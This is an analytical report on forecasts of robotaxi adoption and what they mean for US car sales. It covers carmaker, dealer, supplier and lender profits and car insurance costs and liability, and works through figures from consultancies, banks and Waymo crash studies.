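McKinsey expects private cars' share of passenger miles worldwide to fall from 45% to 29%, while robotaxis and similar new services rise to just 8%. Public transport, bicycles and scooters also gain. Axios' *Private car use will decline globally, researchers project* quotes a McKinsey researcher who also expects crowded cities to make ownership more expensive. Self-driving cars would therefore explain only part of the 30% fall. The same researcher puts the private car's share of US transport at about 80%. To reach 12 million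 in 2035 from about 16 million in 2026, US sales would have to fall by more than 3% a year.

Autonews' *Авторынку США предрекли мощное падение. Продажи машин сократятся на 2 млн*, a Russian news report from 2026, covers a forecast that US car sales will fall by 2 million by 2040 because of robotaxis and a lower birth rate. This forecast has the same problem, since fewer births would reduce sales even without robotaxis.

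### What banks and consultancies expect now

Goldman Sachs estimates that there will be 3 million self-driving vehicles on US roads in 2035, about 1% of the total, and calls the effect on the number of vehicles negligible. It estimates that a private car costs 77 cents to $1.00 a mile and that ride-hailing today costs more than $2 a mile. It adds that many people might prefer to own a self-driving car and pay a monthly fee for remote help if they could sleep on the way.

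The 3 million vehicles are probably not all robotaxis. Goldman Sachs expects 6 million robotaxis worldwide to bring in $415 billion in 2035, or about $69,000 each. At that rate, the $48 billion US market it forecasts would support only about 700,000 robotaxis. If each replaced three to seven private cars, the country would have 0.5% to 1.4% fewer vehicles. If all 3 million were robotaxis, the decline would be 2% to 6%, which is harder to call negligible.

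Goldman Sachs's range of 10 to 13 million sales a year is for an extreme, undated case in which all travel moves to shared self-driving vehicles. Goldman Sachs does not give the lifetime mileage or the share of empty miles it assumed. If people travel as far as they do now, without sharing rides more, and 20% of miles are empty, vehicles would have to last 288,000 to 375,000 miles to keep sales in that range. If 46% of miles are empty, they would have to last 428,000 to 556,000 miles. The range is reasonable for an efficient fleet but too low for one that runs like Waymo's.

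Morgan Stanley's *Robotaxis Enter the Fast Lane* (2026) forecasts 2.5 million robotaxis worldwide by 2035, about 70% of them in the United States and China. It says robotaxis could become a viable alternative to owning a car, but gives no figure for ownership or car sales. It also forecasts that the industry will break even by 2028 and that, once fleets are large, each vehicle could earn a net margin above 40% in developed markets. Riders would then pay at least $1.67 for every dollar of cost, which would give households less reason to sell their cars.

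Kunde reports that McKinsey's newest forecast is for 1 million to 2.5 million robotaxis and driverless shuttles worldwide in 2035, in a market worth $190 billion to $430 billion. That is $172,000 to $190,000 per vehicle, more than twice Goldman Sachs's figure. To earn that much, a robotaxi driving 60,000 miles a year would have to average about $3 a mile, including miles driven empty. Shuttles that carry many people, or revenue from sources other than fares, may explain part of the difference. But if fares stay near $3 a mile, owning an average new car is cheaper for anyone who drives more than about 3,100 miles a year. The robotaxi market could therefore be large even if car ownership falls only slightly. In McKinsey's *The view to 2040 and beyond*, a McKinsey partner describes the promise of shared self-driving vehicles as "not necessarily replacing the private car".

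Boston Consulting Group (BCG) expects 700,000 to 3 million robotaxis worldwide by 2035, according to Messe Frankfurt's *The Evolution of the Robotaxi* (2026). The IEA gives the same range, but one figure may have come from the other, in which case they are a single forecast. In *Here at Last*, BCG expects robotaxis to compete mainly with taxis and ride-hailing, which would limit their effect on car sales.

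The Irish Times' *Big reduction in costs could see explosion of robot car services* (2026) also forecasts rapid growth in robot car services as costs fall. Growth in rides alone is weak evidence of how many cars people will own.

### Wrong dates and wrong mechanisms

| Forecast | Horizon | Main assumptions | Result | By December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barclays, 2015 | 2040 | Most new cars drive themselves by about 2025; families share one | US sales of 9.5 million; 100 million cars | Start date missed; about 16 million sales and 300 million vehicles |
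| Bloomberg New Energy Finance and McKinsey, 2016 | 2030 | Electric, shared and self-driving cars spread together | Four in ten cars autonomous in some cities | Very unlikely to be met |
| Arbib and Seba, 2017 | 2030 | Approval in 2021; 16¢ a mile; 1.9 people per vehicle mile | 95% of US passenger miles in fleets; 44 million cars; 5.6 million sales | Start date missed; fares 20 to 29 times higher |
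| Leonard and colleagues, 2020 | 2030 or later | Gradual spread by region | No widespread driverless service for at least a decade | Right so far |
| McKinsey, 2023 | 2035 | Cities discourage cars; other transport grows | US sales 30% below 2015 | Sales still near the 2015 level; too early to score |
| BCG, 2026 | 2035 | Robotaxis mainly replace taxis and ride-hailing | 0.7 to 3 million robotaxis worldwide | Over 10,000; too early to score |
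| Goldman Sachs, 2026 | 2035 | Robotaxi costs below $1 a mile; households can also buy self-driving cars | 3 million self-driving vehicles in the US; negligible effect on the total | Too early to score |
| Goldman Sachs, 2026, extreme case | None | All travel moves to shared fleets | US sales of 10 to 13 million | Condition not met |
| Morgan Stanley, 2026 | 2035 | Costs fall 20% in three years; break-even by 2028 | 2.5 million robotaxis worldwide | Too early to score |
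| McKinsey, 2026, reported by Kunde | 2035 | Cautious and optimistic cases | 1 to 2.5 million vehicles worldwide | Too early to score |

If a forecast was wrong only about timing, pushing every date later would fix it. An error about how self-driving cars affect ownership or sales is more serious, because the predicted result would not follow even after the technology arrived. Evidence from places where the technology already works can distinguish the two errors.

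Barclays got the timing wrong, and the mechanism behind its forecast has hardly been tested. The same is true of the RethinkX forecast. Late approval could explain why car dealers didn't disappear by 2024, as Arbib and Seba expected, but not why robotaxis already in service charge at least 20 times the forecast price or drive nearly half their miles empty. Arbib and Seba could reply that they assumed fierce competition and cheap, purpose-built vehicles, which most cities don't have yet. But neither McKinsey nor Goldman Sachs forecasts costs anywhere near 16 cents a mile for 2035.

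RethinkX's *Transport-as-a-Service*, a later page, still predicts 95% within ten years of approval but leaves out the year 2030. Waymo already has permission to carry passengers in several cities, so people could disagree about whether the ten years have begun. A forecast that depends on approval needs to define it clearly, for example as the first year in which robotaxis may legally serve areas where half of Americans live.

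Forecasters have also revised their forecasts in different directions. Goldman Sachs raised its estimate of the US robotaxi market in 2030 from $7 billion to $19 billion. MOVEMNT's *Latest McKinsey report concludes autonomous technology is developing rapidly* describes a survey in which the expected date for robotaxis at scale moved from 2029 to 2030, and for private self-driving cars from 2030 to 2032.

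It is too early to check forecasts for 2035 or 2040, but some include earlier milestones. Goldman Sachs expects about 1 million robotaxis worldwide in 2030. To get there from a little over 10,000 in late 2026, the total would have to roughly triple every year, reaching about 35,000 at the end of 2027 and 100,000 at the end of 2028. The 20,000 that Waymo plans would be more than half of the 2027 figure. After 2030, growth of 43% a year would reach the 6 million forecast for 2035.

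## Working out what carmakers, dealers and suppliers gain or lose

Many carmakers could lose money even if car sales stay near 16 million a year, because their profit also depends on the price of each vehicle, who buys it, and who collects the fares afterwards. A robotaxi brings in money for years, but most of it may go to another company that owns the car or supplies the driving software.

### Profit on a sale and profit on the miles

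General Motors (GM) made an adjusted operating profit of $3.59 billion in North America in the third quarter of 2026, or 8.7% of its revenue there (24/7 Wall St., *General Motors Q3 2026*, 2026). It sold 670,974 vehicles in the United States that quarter (Stine, *GM reports Q3 2026 earnings*, 2026). Dividing the profit by the number of vehicles gives $5,350 a vehicle. That is too high because the profit also covers Canada and Mexico, so the estimates below use $5,000.

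Other carmakers earn much less per vehicle. Hyundai (2026) reported revenue of 95.2 trillion won in the first half of the year, an operating margin of 5.6%, and two million vehicles delivered. That works out to an operating profit of about 2.7 million won per vehicle, or about $1,900 at 1,400 won to the dollar.

Goldman Sachs forecasts that robotaxis will earn a worldwide gross profit of about $150 billion in 2035 from some 6 million vehicles, or $25,000 per vehicle. The forecast assumes that one company builds the cars, runs them and keeps the whole margin. The next table compares this with other arrangements. It assumes that a private car lasts 187,500 miles and a robotaxi 300,000 miles over five years. The $50,000 price comes from a reported Hyundai order, and the software fee of 20 cents a mile is invented.

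| What the carmaker does | Who supplies the driving software | Profit per vehicle | Per vehicle mile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sells a private car | Nobody; the owner drives | $5,000 | 2.7¢ |
| Sells a $50,000 robotaxi to a fleet, at GM's margin | The fleet company | $4,350 | 1.5¢ |
| Runs its own fleet and pays for software | Another company | $65,000 (gross) | 22¢ |
| Runs its own fleet with its own software | The carmaker | $125,000 (gross) | 42¢ |

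The last two rows look better than they are, because gross profit still has to pay for research and head offices. An earlier, undated forecast by Goldman Sachs put the cost of driving a robotaxi at 58 cents a mile in 2040, and close to $1 with those items included. That difference of about 40 cents would use up nearly all of the 42 cents in the table. In 2030 the full cost would still be about $12 a mile. A carmaker that spread its research over a small fleet could therefore have a high gross margin and still lose money.

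Selling robotaxis to someone else's fleet is safer, but it may not make up for lost private sales. A robotaxi that drives 20% of its 300,000 miles empty carries passengers for 240,000 miles, the lifetime mileage of 1.28 private cars. If all of those trips would otherwise have been in private cars, the industry loses $6,400 of profit on private sales and earns $4,350 from selling the robotaxi.

An individual carmaker has a stronger reason to supply fleets than the industry as a whole does. Hyundai delivered 489,656 vehicles in the United States in the first half of 2026, about 6% of the market. If brands lose sales to robotaxis in proportion to their market share, Hyundai would bear only about 6% of the losses but keep all of the profit on the robotaxis it builds. Every other carmaker has the same incentive, so they could all compete for fleet orders even if this reduced their combined profit.

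### Robotaxis as a share of car sales

Counterpoint Research's *Global Robotaxi L4 Vehicle Sales Market to Reach $54 Billion by 2035* (2026) forecasts that fleets will buy 1.3 million robotaxis in 2035. The title's $54 billion implies an average price of about $41,500. The United States and China would account for over four fifths of the sales. China would buy slightly more than the United States, so American fleets would buy at most about 650,000, or 4% of today's US car sales.

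The world buys roughly 90 million cars and other light vehicles a year, so 1.3 million would be about 1.4% of the total. S&P Global Mobility expects only about 500,000 in 2035, less than 1% of sales. Goldman Sachs is more optimistic than either, forecasting growth from 1 million robotaxis in 2030 to 6 million in 2035. At a steady growth rate, fleets would have to add 1.8 million in the last year, before replacing any old ones. Counterpoint's forecast fits Goldman's only if growth slows well before 2035.

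At GM's margin, carmakers would earn about $4.7 billion from selling all the world's robotaxis, worth $54 billion. Even at twice that margin, they would earn less than GM alone, which expects an adjusted profit of $14.5 billion to $15.5 billion in 2026. Counterpoint thinks purpose-built robotaxis could become one of the most profitable types of vehicle for carmakers that cut their costs enough, but it sells its full forecast to companies hoping to enter that market.

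### What changes when fleets buy the cars

Unlike a household, which compares a few cars and buys one, a fleet company can ask several carmakers to bid for an order of 20,000. If the winner gives a 10% discount on a $50,000 vehicle, it gives up $5,000 in revenue, more than the $4,350 profit it would make at GM's margin. It can recover part of the discount because a fleet order needs no showroom, little advertising and no stock of unsold cars.

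Large orders also keep factories busy. 金融界's *现代汽车为Waymo造车* (2026), a Chinese report on Hyundai's deal with Waymo, notes that fleet volumes are more predictable than retail sales, provided the robotaxi companies expand as planned. Those plans can depend on technical progress. Uber has agreed to take 10,000 R2 sport utility vehicles from the electric carmaker Rivian and could raise the order to 40,000, but only if certain self-driving targets are met, according to S&P Global Mobility. If Rivian built enough capacity for 40,000 and the technology fell short, it would need other buyers for three quarters of those vehicles.

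**Brand and trim.** In the *Q2 2026 Letter to Shareholders* (2026), GM's chief executive, Mary Barra, credited the company's pickups and SUVs for strong demand in North America. Households pay extra for a large engine, a leather interior or a brand they like. A robotaxi rider chooses an app and a price, so a fleet operator will pay for better seats only if riders pay higher fares for them. The operator has almost no use for a pickup, since Waymo's trips in California carry 1.4 passengers on average. Carmakers that depend on expensive trucks would lose more profit than makers of small cars for each private sale that disappears, and would find it harder to replace.

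**Number of models.** A carmaker selling mainly to self-driving fleets could manage with far fewer variants and spend less on designing them. Hyundai plans to launch or refresh more than 100 models by 2030, while Waymo needs only a few for its fleet: the discontinued Jaguar I-PACE, the Ojai, whose body comes from the Chinese carmaker Zeekr, and now Hyundai's Ioniq 5. Fleets won't necessarily settle on one design. Uber, for example, wants different vehicles for different riders and sells rides at several levels of comfort.

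Counterpoint expects most companies to move from adapted cars to purpose-built ones. Waymo's Ioniq 5 is an ordinary electric car adapted for driverless service. The changes include duplicate hardware and powered doors (최, 2026, *호세 무뇨스 현대차 "웨이모에 로보택시 인도 시작⋯자율주행 선구자 될 것*). Tesla designed the Cybercab for driverless use from the start.

Sales volume will largely decide how soon carmakers design vehicles specifically for self-driving fleets. A new design that costs $1 billion to develop adds $2,000 to the cost of each vehicle if the carmaker sells 500,000, but $20,000 if it sells 50,000. A carmaker that adapts an existing model has already spread most of the development cost over household sales, and it can sell the cars to households if the fleet cancels. The problem is worse in Europe, where the only EU-wide approval allows 1,500 fully automated vehicles of each type a year, according to *Hyundai's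 answer to the EV slowdown* (Popa, 2026). Five years of sales at that limit would total 7,500 vehicles, and the design would add about $133,000 to the cost of each. National approvals can allow more, but each applies only in the country that grants it.

A car that could last 400,000 miles would be valuable to a fleet but worth little extra to a household that drives 10,000 miles a year. Suppose a $35,000 robotaxi lasts 300,000 miles and a tougher version costs $40,000 and lasts 400,000. The tougher version costs the fleet 10 cents a mile instead of 11.7. A fleet that drives 6 billion miles a year would then buy 15,000 vehicles a year instead of 20,000, and the carmaker's revenue would fall from $700 million to $600 million. Carmakers therefore have little reason to offer the tougher version unless they fear that a competitor will or they own the fleet themselves.

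### Building the cars and running the service

Tesla has gone further than any other large carmaker by building its robotaxis, writing the driving software and running the service itself. It therefore doesn't have to share the fare with another company. It can also choose between keeping a Cybercab and selling it to a household for $29,990 plus a monthly fee.

The fleet's owner also bears the risk that fares will fall. Suppose a robotaxi carries passengers for 33,000 miles a year at a direct cost of $1 for each of those miles. At a fare of $1.50 a mile, it earns a gross profit of $16,500 a year. If competition cuts the fare to $1.10, the profit drops by 80%, to $3,300. A carmaker that had sold the vehicle to another company would already have been paid.

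Owning a fleet also ties up capital. A fleet of 20,000 Cybercabs would be worth about $600 million at the retail price, not counting depots and chargers. A company of Tesla's size could manage that. Developing software that can drive without supervision is harder, and Tesla still drives far fewer unsupervised miles than Waymo.

Hyundai has kept a smaller stake in this strategy. In 2024 it put about $1 billion into Motional, its self-driving company, according to 최. Motional now gives paid driverless rides in Las Vegas through Uber's app, though it launched with only a handful of vehicles (Dnistran, in *Hyundai's Robotaxi Service Is Now Fully Driverless*). Hyundai can still sell cars to Waymo if Motional fails.

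### Supplying someone else's fleet

Waymo (2024) announced its partnership with Hyundai in October 2024, soon after Hyundai started a "foundry" business to build vehicles for self-driving companies. S&P Global's *Hyundai to supply Waymo with 50,000 Ioniq 5 autonomous vehicles by 2028* describes a reported order worth up to $2.5 billion, or $50,000 a vehicle. Hyundai's chief executive, José Muñoz, has publicly promised only "tens of thousands". Even 25,000 a year would be under 3% of Hyundai's US sales.

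The order came at a useful time for Hyundai, because American demand for electric cars had slowed after the federal tax credit ended. Other carmakers were writing down the value of their electric factories. Hyundai switched part of its Georgia plant to hybrids and looked for fleets to buy the electric cars. Muñoz said in September that the robotaxi manufacturing business was already profitable, but commercial deliveries to Waymo had not yet started, so his claim is weak evidence of profit at large volumes. 김 (2026), in *호세 무뇨스 현대차 CEO “웨이모에 아이오닉 5 내달 공급…해외 수출도*, reported in November that Hyundai would supply the dedicated robotaxis from December and export some of them.

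Hyundai receives only part of what Waymo spends on each Ioniq 5 robotaxi. Waymo's system is installed at a plant in Arizona, and Popa cites a Morgan Stanley estimate of $125,000 for a finished Ojai. If a finished Ioniq 5 costs Waymo close to that much, the sensors, computers and installation cost more than the car itself.

Hyundai also depends on Waymo, which buys from Hyundai's competitors. But Waymo depends on its suppliers too, and it needed new ones after Jaguar stopped making the I-PACE. Muñoz says other self-driving companies are interested in Hyundai's cars. A carmaker with several such customers could resist demands for discounts much better than one that sells only to Waymo.

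Investors still doubt Hyundai's larger plan. Lee (2026), in *Hyundai Motor's tech bets face headwinds as core business loses steam*, writes that earnings from robots, software and self-driving are still years away, while labour disputes, US tariffs and Chinese competition hurt the ordinary car business. Hyundai's shares had fallen about 60% from their June peak by mid-October. These doubts apply more to Hyundai's spending on its own driving software than to the Waymo order, since Waymo pays for each car.

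### Selling self-driving to owners

A carmaker can also keep selling cars to households and charge a monthly fee for the driving system. GM's Super Cruise, a hands-free Level 2 system, costs $39.99 a month, and the company expects 850,000 subscribers by the end of 2026. GM keeps about 70% of its software and services revenue, compared with 4% to 10% for a typical car sale, according to Carscoops' *GM Keeps 70 Cents Of Every Subscription Dollar* (2026).

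At that margin, a subscriber is worth $336 a year to GM. Someone who paid for ten years would bring in $3,360, two thirds of the profit on the car itself. Even if all 850,000 subscribers paid full price, GM would receive only about $410 million a year, compared with revenue of $50 billion in the third quarter alone (*GM releases 2026 third-quarter results and updates full-year 2026 guidance*, 2026). But the business is growing quickly. Interactive Brokers reported that GM expected just over $200 million from Super Cruise in 2025.

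Goldman Sachs forecasts that consumer software for cars at Levels 3 to 5 could bring in more than $50 billion worldwide in 2035. The number of subscribers this requires depends on the price:

| Monthly price | Subscribers needed for $50 billion a year |
|---|---|
| $39.99 (Super Cruise) | 104 million |
| $99 (Tesla's driver assistance) | 42 million |
| $299 (Cybercab) | 14 million |

At the lowest price, the forecast would require more subscribers than the number of cars sold worldwide in a year. It is more plausible if people pay much more for a car that needs no driver, or if many stay subscribed for years. At $299 a month and a 70% margin, one subscriber would generate about $12,600 in profit over five years, two and a half times GM's profit on a sale. Tesla's margin is probably smaller, because its fee also covers tyres and other maintenance.

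GM has no such product yet. It plans to offer eyes-off highway driving, which is only Level 3 automation, first on the electric Cadillac Escalade IQ, possibly in 2028. Petrol SUVs and pickups would follow, but GM has set no date for them, according to EconoTimes' *GM Plans Eyes-Off Driving* (2026).

This strategy protects sales of the profitable trucks that fleets don't want, and households pay for the vehicles. But the carmaker needs good driving software or has to share the fee with a company that has it. Toyota agreed in 2025 to explore putting Waymo's system in private cars. If Waymo took half of a $299 monthly fee, Toyota would have $1,794 a year per car to cover its costs and profit. Waymo could also offer the same system to Toyota's competitors.

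### Leaving the robotaxi business

GM stopped funding its subsidiary Cruise's robotaxi work in December 2024, citing growing competition and the time and money needed to build up the business. A 2026 letter from GM's chief executive, Mary Barra, describes a strategy "refocused" on personal vehicles. The company no longer has to pay for a fleet that might lose money for years, and in October 2026 its board approved $20 billion of share buybacks.

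GM's margin in North America was 8.6% in the second quarter of 2026, up 2.5 points in a year. Barra attributes the improvement to lower warranty costs, smaller losses on electric cars and greater efficiency. Robotaxis were still too few to take sales from any carmaker, so the higher margin doesn't show that GM was right to leave the robotaxi business. The decision will look worse if robotaxis start to replace family SUVs in the suburbs, because GM would lose those sales and collect none of the fares.

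Uber's experience suggests that a company can return to robotaxis later if it spends the money. It sold its self-driving division to Aurora in December 2020 after heavy losses and a fatal accident. By early 2026 it had signed its agreement with Rivian and invested $300 million in the carmaker Lucid, as part of a deal for at least 20,000 SUVs with Nuro's software. But Uber still had millions of riders, whom robotaxi companies wanted to reach. GM's advantage would be its factories, so it might have to return as a supplier, if it returned at all.

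### Dealers, repair shops and lenders

Dealers could lose much more than total car sales suggest. In the earlier example, households gave up 30 million cars over five years and fleets bought 1.25 million robotaxis a year. If fleets order directly from carmakers, as Waymo does, the results for dealers are:

| | Before | During the five years | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total sales a year | 16.0 million | 11.25 million | 15.65 million |
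| Sales through dealers | 16.0 million | 10.0 million | 14.4 million |
| Fall in dealers' sales | | 37.5% | 10% |

For simplicity, the table assumes that all private sales go through dealers, although Tesla sells its cars itself. Dealers would also lose trade-ins, loan commissions and servicing from those customers. Private self-driving cars would hurt dealers less if dealers could sell them, but subscriptions give the carmaker a direct link to the owner after the sale. Hareyan (2026), in *GM is Turning Every Vehicle Into a Subscription Business With 70% Margins*, suggests that dealers may already be losing customers to GM in this way. Some dealers could earn money by maintaining fleets locally.

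Electric cars also reduce dealers' servicing income, even if people still drive them. Most robotaxis are electric, so this effect is easy to confuse with the effect of self-driving. To separate the two, a forecaster can first calculate the change in income from replacing petrol cars with electric ones that people drive, and then the change from replacing those with robotaxis. The next example does this for the 300 billion miles that the 30 million cars drove each year, using AAA's maintenance cost of 11.7 cents a mile for an average new car and an invented 8 cents for an electric one.

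| | Vehicle miles | Spending on maintenance |
|---|---|---|
| Average private cars | 300 billion | $35 billion |
| Electric private cars | 300 billion | $24 billion |
| Electric robotaxis, 20% of miles empty | 375 billion | $30 billion |

The switch to electric cars cuts spending by $11 billion, but robotaxis add back $6 billion because they also drive without passengers. Independent garages could still lose nearly all of that spending, since fleets tend to do routine work in their own depots. Garages that repair old cars would do better for a while if households kept those cars longer. Body shops would lose work if self-driving cars crashed less.

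Lenders would have fewer households to lend to. If private sales settled 1.6 million a year lower and every buyer would have taken a five-year loan, 8 million fewer cars would be under loan at any time. At AAA's average finance charge of $1,184 a year, lenders would collect about $9.5 billion less a year in interest and fees. Robotaxi companies borrow too, but a company as large as Waymo can raise billions at once from banks and investors, without using a carmaker's finance arm or a local credit union. Lenders that own leased cars would also lose money if used-car prices fell below what they expected when they set the lease payments. Lenders to robotaxi companies would have trouble reselling repossessed cars that have no steering wheel, because few people would buy one.

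### Parts makers and factory jobs

A parts maker's future depends on what it makes. Electric cars don't need exhausts, fuel pumps or most gearboxes, whether or not they drive themselves. Self-driving cars add sensors, computers and backup systems. Goldman Sachs's earlier report mentions a Level 2+ car with 8 cameras and a Level 4 vehicle with 29. At those numbers, 1.25 million robotaxis a year would need 36 million cameras, while losing 1.6 million private sales would reduce demand by only 13 million. Camera makers could still earn less per vehicle over time, as fleets learn to use fewer and cheaper sensors.

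Steering and braking suppliers could also gain, because the Ioniq 5 robotaxi has a backup for each system. Makers of steering wheels and luxury interiors would lose. Sales of tyres and brake pads depend more on miles driven than on the number of cars, so robotaxis are less of a threat to their suppliers.

Factory jobs depend directly on how many vehicles a country builds each year and how much work each one takes, and only indirectly on how many cars are on the road. If every vehicle took the same work and imports kept their share, production in the example above would end up close to where it started, but the five-year slump would be long enough for companies to close plants permanently. The losses would also be uneven, since a plant that builds family SUVs could close while one that builds robotaxis adds a shift.

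The new jobs may be in another country. Zeekr builds the Ojai's body in the Chinese city of Ningbo and ships it to Arizona to be fitted with Waymo's equipment, while Hyundai builds the Ioniq 5 in Georgia with a local supply chain. A given number of robotaxis on American streets could therefore support many or few American factory jobs, depending on where the cars are built. Electric cars separately affect jobs, mainly those of workers who build engines and gearboxes, though the hybrids that Hyundai now builds in Georgia still need those parts.

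Factory automation could reduce jobs whatever kind of car people buy. Hyundai plans to use its humanoid robot, Atlas, from 2028 at the Georgia plant that builds Waymo's cars. Employment there could fall while robotaxi orders rise, so a forecaster relying on the plant's job numbers could conclude that self-driving cars had cut jobs when they had added them.

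## Estimating what happens to car insurance

If self-driving cars crash less often, insurers will pay fewer claims, and competition should force them to charge less. The cost of the remaining crashes could also shift from drivers' policies to those of fleets and carmakers. A forecast should separate these two effects, because only the first reduces the total amount the public pays for crashes.

### From claims to premiums

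An insurer's claims cost per mile is the number of claims per mile multiplied by the average cost of a claim. The premium also has to cover expenses and profit:

premium per mile = claims per mile × cost per claim ÷ (1 − share of premium that goes to expenses and profit)

The premium pool is the total that all policyholders pay in a year. It equals each group's premium per mile times its annual miles, added up across the groups.

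*Marketplace of change* (2015), a forecast by the accounting firm KPMG, has usable starting figures. American vehicles had about one accident for every 280,000 miles in 2013, at an average cost of almost $14,000. Claims therefore cost 5 cents a mile, or $150 billion a year over 3 trillion miles. Expenses took about a quarter of personal car premiums, so insurers needed 6.7 cents a mile, or $200 billion a year, to break even. AAA's 2026 figure of 14 cents a mile is much higher because it is for a new car and comes 13 years later.

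Now suppose that half of all miles are self-driven, with 80% fewer claims per mile, each costing 50% more.

| | Human-driven half | Self-driven half | Total | Total before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Miles | 1.5 trillion | 1.5 trillion | 3 trillion | 3 trillion |
| Claims | 5.4 million | 1.1 million | 6.4 million | 10.7 million |
| Cost per claim | $14,000 | $21,000 | | $14,000 |
| **Claims cost** | **$75 billion** | **$22.5 billion** | **$97.5 billion** | **$150 billion** |

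The total cost of claims falls by 35%. It would fall by 30% if each self-driving claim cost twice as much as a claim today, and by only 12.5% if self-driving cars had half as many claims per mile as today's cars, rather than a fifth as many. If people with self-driving cars drove 30% further, the original 35% fall would shrink to about 31%.

Premiums fall by 35% only if insurers' expenses also fall by 35%. If insurers kept spending $50 billion a year on offices, staff and commissions, total premiums would fall by 26%, from $200 billion to $147.5 billion.

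The cost per claim is the least certain input. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body supported by insurers, notes in its summary *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) that minor impacts can damage a driverless car's expensive sensors. But if self-driving cars avoid most of the worst crashes, the average injury claim could cost less. A careful forecast therefore estimates repair and injury costs separately.

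### What Waymo's claims and crashes show

The best-known evidence on claims is a 2024 study by Waymo and the reinsurer Swiss Re (a company that insures insurers). Jang (2026) summarises the results in *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift*. Over 25.3 million driverless miles in San Francisco, Phoenix, Los Angeles and Austin, other people made nine successful or pending claims for property damage and two for injury against Waymo's cars. Human drivers covering the same distance in the same postal areas would have had roughly 75 property damage claims and 25 injury claims.

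Those are reductions of 88% and 92%. Compared only with the newest human-driven cars, which have modern driver assistance, Waymo's reductions were still 86% and 90%, so newer vehicles explain little of the difference. With only two injury claims, however, the true reduction in those claims could be anywhere from about 71% to 99%.

Since then Waymo has driven ten times as far, but its newer figures count crashes instead of claims.

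| | Swiss Re and Waymo | IIHS | Waymo's safety data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driverless miles | 25.3 million | About 50 million, to the end of 2024 | 271.3 million, to June 2026 |
| What it counts | Claims by other people | Crashes a person would normally report to police | Crashes with injuries or airbags |
| Main result | 88% fewer property claims, 92% fewer injury claims | 68% fewer crashes | 82% fewer injury crashes |
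| Serious harm | Not separate | 81% fewer injury crashes | 95% fewer crashes with serious injury or death |
| Who did the work | An insurer with the company | An independent institute, using Waymo's mileage | The company |

Waymo counts every injury crash its cars are in, whoever caused it, and nearly half of those are rear-end crashes. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), the study behind the IIHS figures, found that Waymo's cars ran into the vehicle ahead 91% less often than human drivers did, and were hit from behind 40% less often. In most rear-end crashes the driver behind pays, so Waymo's liability claims should fall further than its crashes, as they did in the Swiss Re study. Claims for damage to the robotaxi itself would fall less.

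#### The human benchmark

Companies have had to report even trivial contacts involving self-driving cars, while human drivers leave about half of all crashes and a third of injury crashes unreported. Waymo corrects for this by raising the injury crash rate for human drivers, assuming that 32% of their injury crashes go unreported. Without that correction, Waymo's cars would have about 74% fewer injury crashes than human drivers, instead of 82% fewer.

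Teoh and colleagues addressed the same problem by reading the crash reports. They removed duplicates, crashes during manual driving or on private property, and events that weren't really crashes, which left 736 crashes involving several companies. The three researchers then judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police, disregarding the car's expensive sensors and company name. Only 22% of the crashes met this test. Of those, 64 involved Waymo cars with no human driver. The judgement is subjective, but it doesn't depend on a national estimate of unreported crashes.

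The mix of roads in the comparison matters at least as much. IIHS found 76% fewer crashes in Phoenix, 71% fewer in Los Angeles and only 35% fewer in San Francisco. Waymo reports 90% fewer injury crashes in San Francisco. The two studies cover different crashes and years, and they also compare Waymo with different human driving. IIHS used the whole urban area except freeways. Waymo gives more weight to the neighbourhoods where its cars drive most, and dense neighbourhoods have more crashes. Its human benchmark is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco, against 1.95 in Phoenix.

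Waymo's benchmark is more useful for an insurer pricing robotaxis on the same streets, provided the adjustment is right, because the wider urban average would be a poor guide to downtown driving. Neither benchmark includes freeways or much snow. IIHS found 4% more crashes for robotaxis than for human drivers in Austin, but its sample was small. Waymo's larger Austin sample now shows 84% fewer injury crashes.

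Waymo has an interest in the result, but it publishes its crash counts and mileage for others to check, and researchers at an institute backed by insurers also found a large reduction. Assuming 80% fewer claims is reasonable for Waymo's current service.

### Whether private self-driving cars would do as well

Another company's cars could be much less safe. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) compared early crash rates in San Francisco. Waymo's driverless cars had 14.1 crashes per million miles, and Uber's human drivers had 15.5. General Motors's Cruise had about 59 in its driverless pilot and 64 after it began full service. Robotaxi companies reported more minor crashes than people do, so the comparison with Uber makes both Waymo and Cruise look worse than it should. Differences in reporting are less likely to explain the gap between Waymo and Cruise,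 though the data for the two companies cover under two million miles in total.

Scott (2026) reports in *Roamly Targets Tesla* that Tesla advertises a safety record about seven times better than that of human drivers, based on more than 15 billion miles driven with its Full Self-Driving system. In most customers' cars, the system is only Level 2, so a driver must be ready to intervene. An insurer therefore can't use this record to estimate how often a Cybercab would crash with no one to take over.

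Ownership could also make a difference. Waymo cleans and inspects its cars in its own depots, while a household might put off repairs or park under a tree that drips sap on the cameras. Tesla's subscription includes routine maintenance, which should help. Private cars would also be on the road at different times from robotaxis and take longer trips once Tesla allows it.

Until privately owned self-driving cars have their own claims record, a forecast could assume 50% to 80% fewer claims. In the earlier example, a 50% reduction cuts the total cost of claims by 12.5%, so much of the uncertainty about premiums comes from whether Waymo's record applies to cars that Waymo doesn't run.

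### Who pays when nobody is driving

After an ordinary crash, the careless driver's insurer usually pays. If the car has no driver, any of three parties might have to pay. The owner's insurer may have to pay simply because it covers the car. A fleet operator may have to pay if it was at fault, for instance because its remote staff gave bad instructions. The manufacturer has to pay under product liability law if a defect in the car or its software caused the harm.

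Waymo owns its fleet, runs the service and wrote the software, so an injured cyclist can make one claim against one company. With a private self-driving car, the cyclist may face an owner who did nothing wrong and a carmaker that denies there was a defect. Proving a defect takes engineers, as well as driving records that the carmaker holds. For a $3,000 repair, proving one would cost more than the claim is worth.

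Britain has decided in advance who pays first when a self-driving car crashes. Under the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, if an insured car causes an accident while driving itself, its insurer pays the victims, including an injured owner, without anyone having to prove fault. The insurer can then recover the money from whoever was responsible, such as the maker. It can reduce or refuse payment to an owner who tampered with the software or knowingly failed to install a safety-critical update. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 adds a licensing system in which a company must take legal responsibility for how each approved car drives. The government plans to start the full system in the second half of 2027.

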